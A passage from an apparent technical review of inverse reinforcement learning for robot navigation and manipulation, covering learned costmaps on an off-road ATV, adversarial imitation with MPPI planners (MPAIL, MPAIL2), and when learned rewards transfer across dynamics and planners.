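The planner that drove the ATV was also MPPI, but its settings differed from those used in learning:

| Setting | During learning | On the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per iteration | 2,048 | 512 |
| Iterations per plan | 10 | 1 |
| Time step (s) | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Steps | 75 | 60 |
| Speed limits (m/s) | 2.0 to 15.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Weight on distance to the goal, $\kappa$ | 20 | 10 |

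Triest and colleagues chose the less computationally demanding search and lower speeds to suit the on-board computer and for safety. Using a single iteration handicaps the vehicle less than it would the learner, because the vehicle starts from its previous plan while the learner starts from scratch. Changing the goal weight, however, changes the objective. If crossing some grass adds 15 to the cost and brings the vehicle a metre closer to the goal, crossing is worthwhile at a weight of 20 but not at 10. The ATV should therefore avoid grass more than its demonstrators did, unless the lower speed or some other setting compensates.

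The costs were also learned from drives at up to several times the speed the ATV could reach on its own. A bump that a driver avoids at 10 m/s may be harmless at 3 m/s, but the costmap does not account for speed. On Crusher, learning with one planner and driving with another doubled the rate of safety stops. The ATV trials did not include a costmap learned with the on-board settings, so the effect of the mismatch on the ATV is unknown. Other researchers have removed this mismatch on a small car by learning with the same controller that drives it.

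### Filling in the unseen parts of the map

The group's later systems added cameras and speed. *Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues, 2024) represents each map cell with features from large pretrained vision models and produces maps of cost, speed and uncertainty. Trained on about forty minutes of expert driving, it outperformed several baselines built on geometry or terrain classes, both on recordings and on a real vehicle.

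*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) used roughly four hours of driving from two sites in all four seasons. It replaced the 7.5-second windows with 50-metre segments, because slow driving through difficult terrain covers little ground in that time. It also went back to a single planned path. MPPI finds the best trajectory, and the gradient comes from comparing its visits with the driver's, much as in LEARCH.

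A 50-metre drive in a vehicle two metres wide covers about 1% of TravSUITE's 100-by-100-metre map, so demonstrations alone give a large network little to learn from. The network is therefore also trained on inpainting, which means predicting what the map will look like once later scans have filled its gaps. The training targets come from the recordings, so they don't need to be labelled by hand. On held-out parts of the main site, inpainting reduced the path error from 1.77 to 1.39. At the second site, which supplied no training data, the error fell from 1.54 to 1.40.

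The more flexible cost function again helped less than one might expect. A hand-written formula applied to the inpainted maps, with coefficients tuned by IRL, had errors of 1.46 and 1.40 and matched the network at the new site.

Each TravSUITE network predicts a distribution over 32 possible costs for every cell, so one network can supply the CVaR that previously took 16. During the drive, the risk level rises by 0.02 per update when the vehicle exceeds 5 m/s and falls by as much when it drops below 2 m/s, within limits of 0 and 0.8. The vehicle is then cautious at speed and bolder when it is stuck. Triest and colleagues tested this on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, where the interventions include those for collisions:

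| Costmap | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no inpainting | 1 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Tuned formula on inpainted map | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| TravSUITE, average cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| TravSUITE, adaptive CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |

The paper's summary reports 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speed. The first figure seems to count the small network's collision twice, since going from four interventions to one is a 75% reduction. The speeds in the table differ by 4%. Each system was run only once, and if both had the same true intervention rate, a split of four to one or better in TravSUITE's favour would still occur about 19% of the time. The tuned formula needed no more interventions than the adaptive version and was the fastest, though it led to one collision.

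The training data contained no traffic cones, and with average costs the ATV planned a path straight through the cones on the trail. The spread in the predicted costs was wide enough that the CVaR version went around them through the grass. The risk level was at its maximum of 0.8 for most of the course, so a fixed setting might have done just as well. As in 2023, the planner on board differed from the one used in training. It added limits on sideways acceleration and a model of how the throttle and steering respond, and it enforced a learned speed limit that was not enforced in training.

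### Other ways to get the costs

Several recent methods still learn from where people drive but change the planner or the scale. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) learns costmaps for long routes from satellite images and lidar by passing the error back through a differentiable version of A*. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks across 299 scenes. This scale is possible because overhead maps are public and the drivers needed no special sensors. In trials on a wheeled Warthog robot, the method's route lengths were within 5.5% of the human baseline.

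Other methods measure how the robot copes with the ground. Guaman Castro (2023), one of the researchers on the ATV, predicted costs from what the vehicle feels as it crosses the terrain and included its speed as an input. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, compared the velocity a four-legged robot was told to reach with the velocity it achieved:

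$$v_{\text{error}} = \tfrac12\left[(\bar v_x - v_x)^2 + (\bar v_y - v_y)^2\right].$$

If the command is 1 m/s forwards and the robot moves at only 0.4 m/s, the error is 0.18, and a large error marks the ground as hard to cross. A network learned to predict the resulting score from camera images while a person steered the robot. Less than five minutes of learning was enough for the robot to avoid obstacles in high grass and to follow a footpath for 1.4 kilometres. *SALON* (2024) reports that seconds of such experience gave navigation comparable to methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data.

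Unlike IRL, which infers a driver's preferences, these signals show what the robot can cross, and for grass that is often what matters. They can't show that a driver would rather stay off a smooth lawn or a field of crops, unless the person steering the robot also avoids them and the method treats unvisited ground as bad. Frey and colleagues treat unvisited ground this way by default, using a separate estimate of how familiar the ground looks. A robot also has to touch a hazard, or come close to it, before it can measure it. *ZeST* (Gummadi, Gasparino and colleagues, 2025) avoids that risk by asking a large language model to judge the terrain from images. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) lets the operator state the preference, and adjusts the costmap during a mission when a user ranks one kind of terrain above another.

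In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026) question whether terrain has a cost independent of the vehicle's controller, since a steep slope may overturn a fast vehicle but be safe for a slow one. They train a controller by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, and MPPI scores positions along each rollout by how much reward the controller is expected to collect from there. On 64 simulated routes, the vehicle pitched by more than 0.4 radians 12 times, compared with 84 times for an MPPI planner with an explicit pitch penalty. The method has not yet been used on a real vehicle, and its costs are specific to one controller, so a different controller would need new ones.

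## A small car that learns and plans with the same controller

The ATV learned its costmaps with one version of MPPI and drove with another. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, avoided this mismatch by learning with the same controller that later drives the car. Their method, MPAIL, uses adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's motions from the robot's and its output serves as the reward. Researchers usually discard this reward after training and keep only the policy, but MPAIL keeps the reward and plans with it.

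### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes its training loop. The robot collects trajectories with its current policy, and a classifier takes a training step to distinguish them from the expert's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy, using the classifier's output as the reward. The reward is higher when the classifier labels the robot's behaviour as the expert's.

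GAIL classifies pairs of states and actions. Han and colleagues classify transitions from one state $s$ to the next state $s'$, so the demonstrations don't need to include the expert's actions. A network gives each transition a score $r(s,s')$, which translates into a probability that the transition came from the expert:

$$p(s,s') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r(s,s')}}.$$

Training raises the average of $\log p$ on the expert's transitions and of $\log(1-p)$ on the robot's. Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ be the frequencies of a given transition in the two sets of data. The objective then changes with that transition's score at the rate

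$$\rho_E\,(1-p) - \rho_\pi\,p,$$

which is zero when $p = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. At that point the score is

$$r = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

MPAIL uses this score as the reward. (The published training objective labels the two sets the other way round from the published reward. The labels here follow the reward.)

Suppose the expert takes the outside line through a bend on 80% of laps and the robot on 20%. The outside line then has a reward of $\log 4 = 1.39$ and the inside line −1.39, so the robot takes the outside line more often. If it overshoots to 90%, the rewards become −0.12 for the outside line and 0.69 for the inside line, and it takes the outside line less often. At 80%, both rewards are zero.

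### The link to maximum entropy

In guided cost learning, the lowest possible value of expected cost minus entropy is $-\log Z$. With a reward in place of a cost, $\log Z$ is the highest sum of expected reward and entropy that any policy can reach. With deterministic dynamics and total reward $R$ along a trajectory, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore

$$E_E[R] - \max_\pi\big(E_\pi[R] + H(\pi)\big).$$

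Maximising this likelihood involves choosing a reward that scores the demonstrations as far above the policy's behaviour as possible, while training the policy to close that gap. Ho and Ermon showed that, with a particular penalty on the reward, this becomes the contest between a classifier and a policy. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes how to update the two networks in turn.

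The gradients are also similar. When the classifier outputs $p = \tfrac12$ everywhere, the rate above is half of $\rho_E - \rho_\pi$. This difference, the expert's visits minus the learner's, is the correction that Wulfmeier and colleagues applied to map cells, but here it applies to transitions. As the classifier's outputs move toward 0 and 1, its corrections shrink, whereas the maximum entropy gradient keeps its size until the visits match.

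### Why researchers usually discard the reward

In the bend example, once the robot drives like the expert, the reward is the same for everything either of them does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that, at the end point of GAIL's training, the classifier gives a probability of one half in all cases. If training stops earlier, the reward describes how the expert differs from the robot at that point in training, rather than what the expert wants.

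*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes GAIL as cloning the demonstrated policy without trying to recover a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that even the expert's trajectories need not be optimal under the classifier's reward. According to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) recovers a reward along with the policy by giving the classifier a special structure.

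Keeping only the policy is also convenient. It produces an action in one pass through a network and needs no model of the robot.

### The planner inside the loop

MPAIL has no policy network. At every time step, it plans with MPPI instead, using five iterations of 512 rollouts, each ten steps long. Apart from a weighting described below, the score that replaces a rollout's cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,s_{t+1}) + V(s_H),$$

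where $H = 10$ is the planning horizon. The value $V$ is a second small network that predicts how much discounted reward the robot will collect after the plan ends. It is meant to fix MPPI's short-sightedness. A car that faces away from its goal may find that every plan for the next second looks equally unlike the expert's driving, but $V$ can favour the plans that leave it turned around.

The loop runs as follows:

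1. Drive with MPPI, adding some random noise to the planned action, and record the transitions.
2. Train the classifier on these transitions and the expert's.
3. Train $V$ to predict the reward that the robot went on to collect from each state.
4. Return to step 1.

After training, the same planner drives the robot using the learned reward and value, without the added noise. The two networks together have fewer than 4,000 parameters.

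MPPI can replace the policy because its exponential weighting solves a similar problem. It minimises the expected cost plus a penalty on the relative entropy between the new plan and the previous one, which serves as the reference measure. Han and colleagues prove that this objective agrees with the one for a policy if the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate. The proof applies to the exact solution, which the controller only approximates with 512 samples.

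The value network discounts later rewards by 1% per step, but the planner increases their weight by 1% per step, so the tenth step is weighted by 1.10 instead of 0.90. When the planner used a discount, MPAIL never learned the navigation task described below. Han and colleagues' explanation is that discounting a cost differs from discounting a reward. But if a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, applying the same discount to both leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so this can't be the reason. The larger factor may help because it makes the planner rely more on $V$.

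### What has to generalise

A policy has to give a good action in every state the robot reaches, including states far from any demonstration. A planner works out a new action each time, so Han and colleagues argue that only the reward has to generalise. They criticise policy-based methods for learning a reward and then not using it on the robot.

However, the reward is also a network trained on a few demonstrations. Where neither the expert nor the robot has driven, $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are both zero and the data don't determine the score. The planner helps by using a model to predict where each action leads, but it still needs the reward to rank the results. Whether ranking them is easier than choosing an action directly is an empirical question.

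### Four trajectories and a 40-metre square

In the first test, a simulated car had to drive from near the origin to (10, 10), about 14 metres away. Han and colleagues trained an expert policy on a known reward and recorded four ten-second trajectories from it. The expert sometimes circled near the goal instead of stopping there, which makes the task harder because a learner can get stuck circling at the start. MPAIL's model of the car ignored slipping and suspension.

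In training, the car started within about a metre of the origin. For the test, Han and colleagues spread the starting positions over a 40-by-40-metre square and gave each car a random heading. The planner looks at most 3 metres ahead. The far corner of the square is 42 metres from the goal, and the car covers at most 30 metres in the ten-second test, so cars starting from that corner can't reach the goal in time.

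Cars using MPAIL headed for the goal from many more starting points than cars using GAIL. Some of the GAIL cars didn't move even when they started close to the demonstrated paths, often because they faced away from the goal. A policy trained to copy the expert's actions also behaved erratically. Han and colleagues show final positions and plot final rewards, but don't give a success rate.

MPAIL had a model of the car and GAIL did not, which could explain why MPAIL did better. Han and colleagues therefore ran a version of MPAIL that learned its model during training. It still did better than GAIL, though cars that started far from the data took longer routes. This is good evidence that planning helps, not just the extra information. But they did not plan with GAIL's reward in this test, so it does not separate the effect of using a reward on the robot from the effect of learning a different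 reward.

Another experiment suggests that the value $V$, rather than the reward, was what generalised. Without $V$, cars that started facing the wrong way often drove around at random and never returned to the demonstrated paths. With a ten-step horizon, performance fell as the classifier became more precise, because random plans were less likely to reach anything it would reward. Han and colleagues conclude that the reward keeps the car near the demonstrations, while the value guides it back from elsewhere.

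That weakens the argument for transfer. $V$ predicts how much reward this robot will collect with this controller in this environment. It learns from wherever the robot drove during training, so it may have been trained on the test positions even though the expert's data did not include them. Moving the goal or changing the car would require a new $V$, even if the reward still applied.

Even with a planner in the loop, MPAIL took about 45 minutes to train on this task, the same as GAIL, and it needed less than half as many interactions to reach the best performance. It did not have this advantage on cart-pole, a standard balancing task where it also had to learn the model. On a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, MPAIL learned to walk, but more slowly than GAIL, because random sampling covers many dimensions poorly.

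### One recording on a real car

The real-world test used a small radio-controlled car and a single recording of 240 time steps, or 12 seconds of driving. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and wheel encoders measured its speed. The recording contained no steering commands or headings, so the car's direction round the track had to be inferred from successive positions, which are only 5 centimetres apart at 1 m/s. In training, both GAIL and MPAIL sometimes drove the wrong way round. Han and colleagues suspect that measurement noise obscured the order of the positions.

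They trained three systems in simulation and then ran them on the car without further training. GAIL drove with its policy. IRL-MPC discarded that policy and gave GAIL's reward to MPPI, which is the usual procedure of learning a reward first and planning with it later. MPAIL used its planner throughout. The cross-track error is the sideways distance from the demonstrated path:

| System | Mean error (m) | Largest error (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
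|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy alone | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| IRL-MPC, reward learned first | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Expert | – | – | 1.0 |

MPAIL was more accurate than the other two and drove about twice as fast, so it didn't gain its accuracy by driving slowly. It was still 30% slower than the expert.

The evidence is thin, coming from one track, one small vehicle and one demonstration. The figures cover only the best five laps, so they don't measure how reliably each system performs. GAIL had not reliably learned the task even in simulation, and on the real car it kept leaving the path or driving in circles. Its result therefore doesn't show how a well-trained policy would compare with a planner.

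The comparison between GAIL and IRL-MPC is the most direct test of using a reward instead of a policy, because both come from the same training run. Planning reduced the mean error by a third, which suggests that the reward contained information the policy did not use. But the largest error hardly changed, the car drove more slowly, and Han and colleagues had to tune the planner by hand before it could use the reward.

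They attribute the further gain from IRL-MPC to MPAIL to having the planner in the learning loop, but the two systems also differ in other ways. IRL-MPC used $\log p$ as its reward, which is never positive, while MPAIL used $\log p - \log(1-p)$. The reported version of IRL-MPC also planned without a value function, and removing the value function $V$ from MPAIL made it fail in simulation. Adding GAIL's value function to IRL-MPC made the driving worse, often sending the car round in circles. This may be because the value function had learned to predict the returns of a policy that drove in circles. That result fits the idea that the value function and the planner should learn together, but a version of IRL-MPC with a value function trained for its own planner would have tested this directly.

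On the real recording, MPAIL's rewards ranged only from 0.018 to 0.022, compared with −3 to 3 on synthetic demonstrations. A reward of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of 50.5%, so the classifier barely distinguished the expert from the robot. Han and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous recording. They also penalized the network's weights only in this experiment, which probably contributed. Close imitation would also narrow the range.

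MPPI can use such small differences because its temperature falls to a minimum of 0.00001 during training. At that temperature, a plan that scores 0.0001 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. At the ATV's temperature of 20, all plans would have nearly equal weight. Learning with the same controller solves the problem of scale for that controller, but anyone who uses the reward with a different planner has to solve it again.

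### Training directly on robot arms

*Planning from Observation and Interaction*, a follow-up, first appeared in February 2026. The two arms that learned from camera recordings used its method, MPAIL2, which needs no simulator. The arms, a Franka and a Kinova, each had a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and Han and colleagues gave them 10 to 15 demonstrations per task.

To plan from images, a robot must predict what its cameras will see. MPAIL2 compresses each observation into 512 numbers, learns how actions change them, and uses this compressed description to plan seven steps ahead. It also brings back a policy network, which proposes about 5% of the plans that MPPI considers. The reward network is trained to minimise the average reward of the robot's transitions minus that of the expert's, instead of the classifier's loss, with a penalty that keeps the slope of the reward close to 1.

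The table gives success rates in per cent over three training runs. The last column is for a policy trained to copy the expert's actions, which MPAIL2 never received:

| Task | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, final checkpoint | Trained without the planner, best checkpoint | Copied actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100 | 62 | 64 | 94 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82 | 68 | 16 | 12 |
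| Put a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 34 |
| Push a block, learning from the fixed camera's video | 63 | 59 | 29 | 26 |

The robot learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes, including resets. A reinforcement learning baseline with hand-designed or hand-labelled rewards failed at every task within the same number of attempts. Copying did worse at picking and placing because the arm continued the recorded motion after missing the block, whereas MPAIL2 learned to go back and try again. But at the final checkpoints, copying was clearly better at pushing the block and about equal at placing the mug, so part of MPAIL2's lead depends on choosing the checkpoint afterwards.

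Training without the planner lowered the success rate on every task, but late in training the robot did better with the planner switched off. At the final checkpoints of a simulated pushing task, switching it off raised success from 34% to 63% when the robot followed the policy's average action, and to 78% when it sampled actions from the policy. The learned reward agreed with the true reward as well as before, so it did not cause the planner's lower success rate. Planning with a reward had worked better than following a policy on the small car, but the car's policy had never learned the task, whereas the pushing policy had learned from the planner's attempts.

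It is harder to establish whether the reward measures progress. On the real pushing task, the reward was higher in episodes where the block ended closer to the goal. Untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size but random sign, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. Training set the sign, but Han and colleagues warn that the size of the correlation is not evidence of a good reward.

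They also compared rewards for transitions with rewards for states and actions in simulation. Late in training, the transition rewards still ranked the robot's episodes somewhat in line with the true reward, with a rank correlation of 0.27, while the state-action rewards had a correlation of zero. By then the robot acted like the expert in good and bad episodes alike, so only the outcomes distinguished them. The robot succeeded equally often with either kind of reward.

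Han and colleagues also ran their transfer test on the pushing task, again reversing the direction. Starting with the earlier networks, the robot reached its best success rate of 90% after 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes from scratch. At the final checkpoints, however, the success rate was 64% with the earlier networks and 80% from scratch. Without the planner, reusing the networks lowered the best success rate from 53% to 14%. They suggest that a planner can ignore an old policy that no longer fits the task.

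They then kept only the networks for seeing and predicting, and trained the reward, value and policy from scratch. The robot learned the new task about as fast as when they kept everything, so the time saved came from what it had already learned about its cameras and how blocks move, not from the old reward.

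## When a learned reward still works after the robot, planner or scene changes

Abbeel and Ng's claim that rewards are transferable applies when the robot's body, its planner or the scene changes but the task stays the same. It doesn't cover a new task, such as pushing a block the opposite way. Matching the demonstrations is weak evidence that a reward will transfer, because a wrong reward can match them perfectly. In the studies of human reaching, for example, quite different weights reproduced the same arm movement.

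### Rewards that differ by a potential

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount, one can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, known as a potential, and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

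As with the progress score for the hinged box, the added terms cancel from step to step. Over a whole trajectory, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It is the same for all trajectories from that start, so the optimal policy and the likelihood in the maximum entropy model don't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown. In IRL, the learned reward can include a potential without anyone noticing, because the demonstrations fit equally well with or without it.

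Suppose a robot starts at A, where "left" leads to B and "right" leads to C. The next move earns 1 from B and 0 from C, so left is correct. Without discounting, a potential of 5 at B gives learned rewards of 5 for left, 0 for right, −4 for the move from B and 0 for the move from C. Left still has the higher total, $5 - 4 = 1$ compared with 0.

Now someone rewires the robot so that left leads to C and right leads to B. The learned reward assigns $5 + 0 = 5$ to going left and $0 - 4 = -4$ to going right, so the robot goes left and gets a true reward of 0.

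The robot fails because the learner gave the reward of 5 to the action "left". If it had rewarded the move from A to B instead, "right" would now earn $5 - 4 = 1$ and "left" would earn 0, so the robot would choose correctly. On the original robot, "left" always led to B, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which reward is correct.

### Transfer tests of adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a policy against a classifier, as GAIL does, but gives the classifier the form

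$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$. Once the robot behaves like the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Unlike GAIL's reward, $f$ still varies at this point, but it mainly rewards copying the expert. In the example, a maximum entropy expert goes left with probability 0.73. So $f$ is −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right and 0 afterwards, and the rewired robot would again go left.

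They therefore split $f$ into two networks, $g$ and $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The network $h$ can learn the potential, and $g$ is the reward to keep. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then after training $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues first tested whether a learned reward still works after the dynamics change in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only one state carried a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward depended only on the state. They then replaced all the transition probabilities. A policy optimised for the state-only reward did as well as one optimised for the true reward, but a policy optimised for a learned reward on states and actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

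In a continuous-space experiment, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round the left side during training and the right side during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The other methods had learned to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

The last transfer test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned its body and crawled with its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The new policy scored 130, compared with −59 for the old GAIL policy and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward clearly transferred, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward. An adversarial version of guided cost learning scored about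 −44, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the method had already done poorly with the intact ant.

Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when the robot, planner and scene stay the same. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward on states and actions. The true reward for this task probably depends on actions too, for example through a penalty on effort.

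### Whether robot tasks meet the conditions

The theorem behind these tests assumes that both the true and the learned reward depend only on the state, and that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly. It also requires the dynamics to be decomposable, which means that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it works under any dynamics.

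The left-right world fails this condition because no state can lead to both A and B. Adding 3 to the reward at A and subtracting 3 at B and C leaves the total reward of every run unchanged, since each run passes A once and then either B or C. But if a new robot can finish directly from A, the adjusted reward gives it 3 for the shortcut and 1 for going through B, while the true rewards are 0 and 1.

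Robot tasks often violate the assumption that the true reward depends only on the state, because people care about effort and comfort, which depend on the actions. A limited number of demonstrations also never determines the expert's policy exactly.

A torque-controlled robot in a common kind of simulator is not strictly decomposable, although Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments are. The simulator computes the new velocity $v'$ first and then moves the joints at that velocity, so the new pose $q'$ always satisfies $q' - v'\Delta t = q$. All the states that can follow a given state therefore share one value of $q' - v'\Delta t$, and no chain of links reaches a state with a different value. Because the previous pose can be computed from the current state, a state-only reward can contain a hidden potential by rewarding the change in pose since the last step. The potential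 is harmless as long as velocity still gives the previous pose, which is true even for a heavier arm or an ant with shrunken legs.

A second theorem in the same paper, that a reward must depend on the state alone to transfer to all dynamics, is too strong. The reward for moving from A to B also depended on the next state, yet it worked on the rewired robot. By Ng, Harada and Russell's result, it would work under any other dynamics too.

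### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Demonstrating the same task on robots that behave differently can also expose a potential. A reward of 5 for "left" fits an expert's demonstrations on the original robot but cannot also fit those on the rewired one.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the two experts' worlds must differ enough for the learned reward to transfer. Earlier work found that, if both experts' policies are known completely, the reward is determined up to a constant when constants are the only potential-based terms that leave behaviour unchanged in both worlds. This condition isn't enough when the number of demonstrations is limited. In the paper's counterexample, actions have almost no effect in either world, so nearly the same behaviour is optimal for any reward.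 Even the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly, but it performs badly in a third world where actions do have an effect.

They measure the difference between two worlds by an angle. The potential-based terms of each world form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest angle between them is always zero, and the angle $\theta$ that matters is the next one. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any other world is at most

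$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. At 90 degrees the squared sine is 0.5, and at 10 degrees it is 0.0076, so the guarantee becomes 66 times weaker. For demonstrations from a single world, they prove that the reward transfers to worlds with sufficiently similar dynamics.

The constants make the guarantee too loose for practical use. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards as large as the entropy weight, two of the factors alone multiply to about $10^{16}$. But the effect of the angle appeared in tests on a grid where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind made the two worlds more different, and the rewards learned from it transferred better to a grid with south wind and to one without wind where the actions had new meanings.

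Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the worlds in which an expert gives demonstrations. Their method picks the world where optimal behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one test, it often chose mazes with unreachable goals. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the other cells had the same reward.

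The loss in a new world provably has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new world but in none of the training worlds, so more demonstrations in those worlds can't reduce it.

In their main experiment, each world had 20 states and five actions. Every method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training worlds, and the researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new worlds. The differences between the training worlds were either uniform or uneven:

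| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniform differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, worlds chosen by the method | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each world in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one world | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions, one world | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one world did worse than copying the expert. The usual argument for IRL predicts the opposite. The reward had a separate weight for every combination of state and action, so nothing prevented it from including potential-based shaping terms. A cost built from a few terrain features can represent far fewer of these terms. The result is therefore mainly a reason for caution about flexible rewards, such as large neural networks, learned from a single robot.

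### Consistency in continuous spaces

These results assume finite sets of states and actions. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) allows continuous states and actions and nonlinear dynamics with random noise. Like Kamoutsi and colleagues, Wang, Zhang and Ringh look for a cost and a value function under which no action is better than the demonstrated ones. They approximate the unknown functions by polynomials, which makes the search a convex problem. As the number of demonstrations and the degree of the polynomials grow, the expert's behaviour becomes optimal for the learned cost.

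The proof assumes known dynamics and features, an optimal expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and starting points spread over the whole state space. It also assumes that the distribution of the next state changes gradually with the state and action. This excludes most deterministic models, because they put all the probability on a single next state, and two such distributions don't overlap unless the states are identical.

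Even then, the learned cost may not be the true one. Wang and colleagues note that an expert who always applies zero control is optimal for a cost of $a^2$ and for a cost of $a^4$. The difference matters if a new task requires either one push of strength 2 or five pushes of strength 1. The single push has the lower total under $a^2$ (4 against 5), but the five small pushes have the lower total under $a^4$ (5 against 16). The estimate converges to the true cost, up to scale, only if no other cost is a solution apart from rescaled versions of the true one.

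### A planner with a different horizon

A reward can also stop working when only the planner changes. A potential cancels over a whole trajectory, but a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead still includes $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$, the discounted potential of the state where its plan ends. In the original left-right world, suppose the potential of 5 is at C instead of B. The learned rewards are then 0 for going left, 5 for going right, 1 for continuing from B and −5 for continuing from C. A planner that looks two steps ahead correctly goes left, since left totals 1 and right totals 0. A planner that looks one step ahead goes right, since it compares 0 for left with 5 for right. Such differences between planners are common in practice. For example, the ATV's planners for learning and driving differed in both horizon and goal weight.

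Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far ahead a learner should look, as set by its discount factor. Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's discount factor, $\gamma$ the learner's and $R$ the largest possible reward. With $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs, the value lost is at most

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} + \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R,$$

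except with probability $\delta$. $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that some candidate reward makes optimal. The first term measures overfitting, which gets worse as the learner looks further ahead. The second measures the error from looking less far ahead than the expert, so the best $\gamma$ can lie below $\gamma_0$.

The bound is too loose to predict the size of this effect. At $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is $90R$, close to the worst possible loss of $100R$. The argument that $\Pi_\gamma$ grows with $\gamma$ also seems to require all candidate rewards to agree on the best immediate action in each state. If rewards can depend freely on states and actions, any policy can be optimal at any $\gamma$, because the reward can be positive for the actions that policy takes and zero for all others.

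The experiments support the conclusion more directly. On four grid tasks with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, the best discount factor $\gamma$ was below 0.99 for both IRL algorithms and every amount of data tested. Choosing $\gamma$ by holding out 20% of the demonstrations worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

Xu and colleagues used the same discount factor for learning and acting, so their finding applies to a reward and a horizon chosen together. It doesn't show that a reward learned with a short horizon suits a planner with a long one. Suppose a driver crosses mud, which has a reward of −2, to reach a road with a reward of 10. If the road lies beyond the learner's horizon, the learner can account for the choice only by giving mud a positive reward, say 1. A planner with a longer horizon would then choose a muddy route to the road, with a total reward of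 11, over a dry one with a total of 10.

### Testing a reward before a robot uses it

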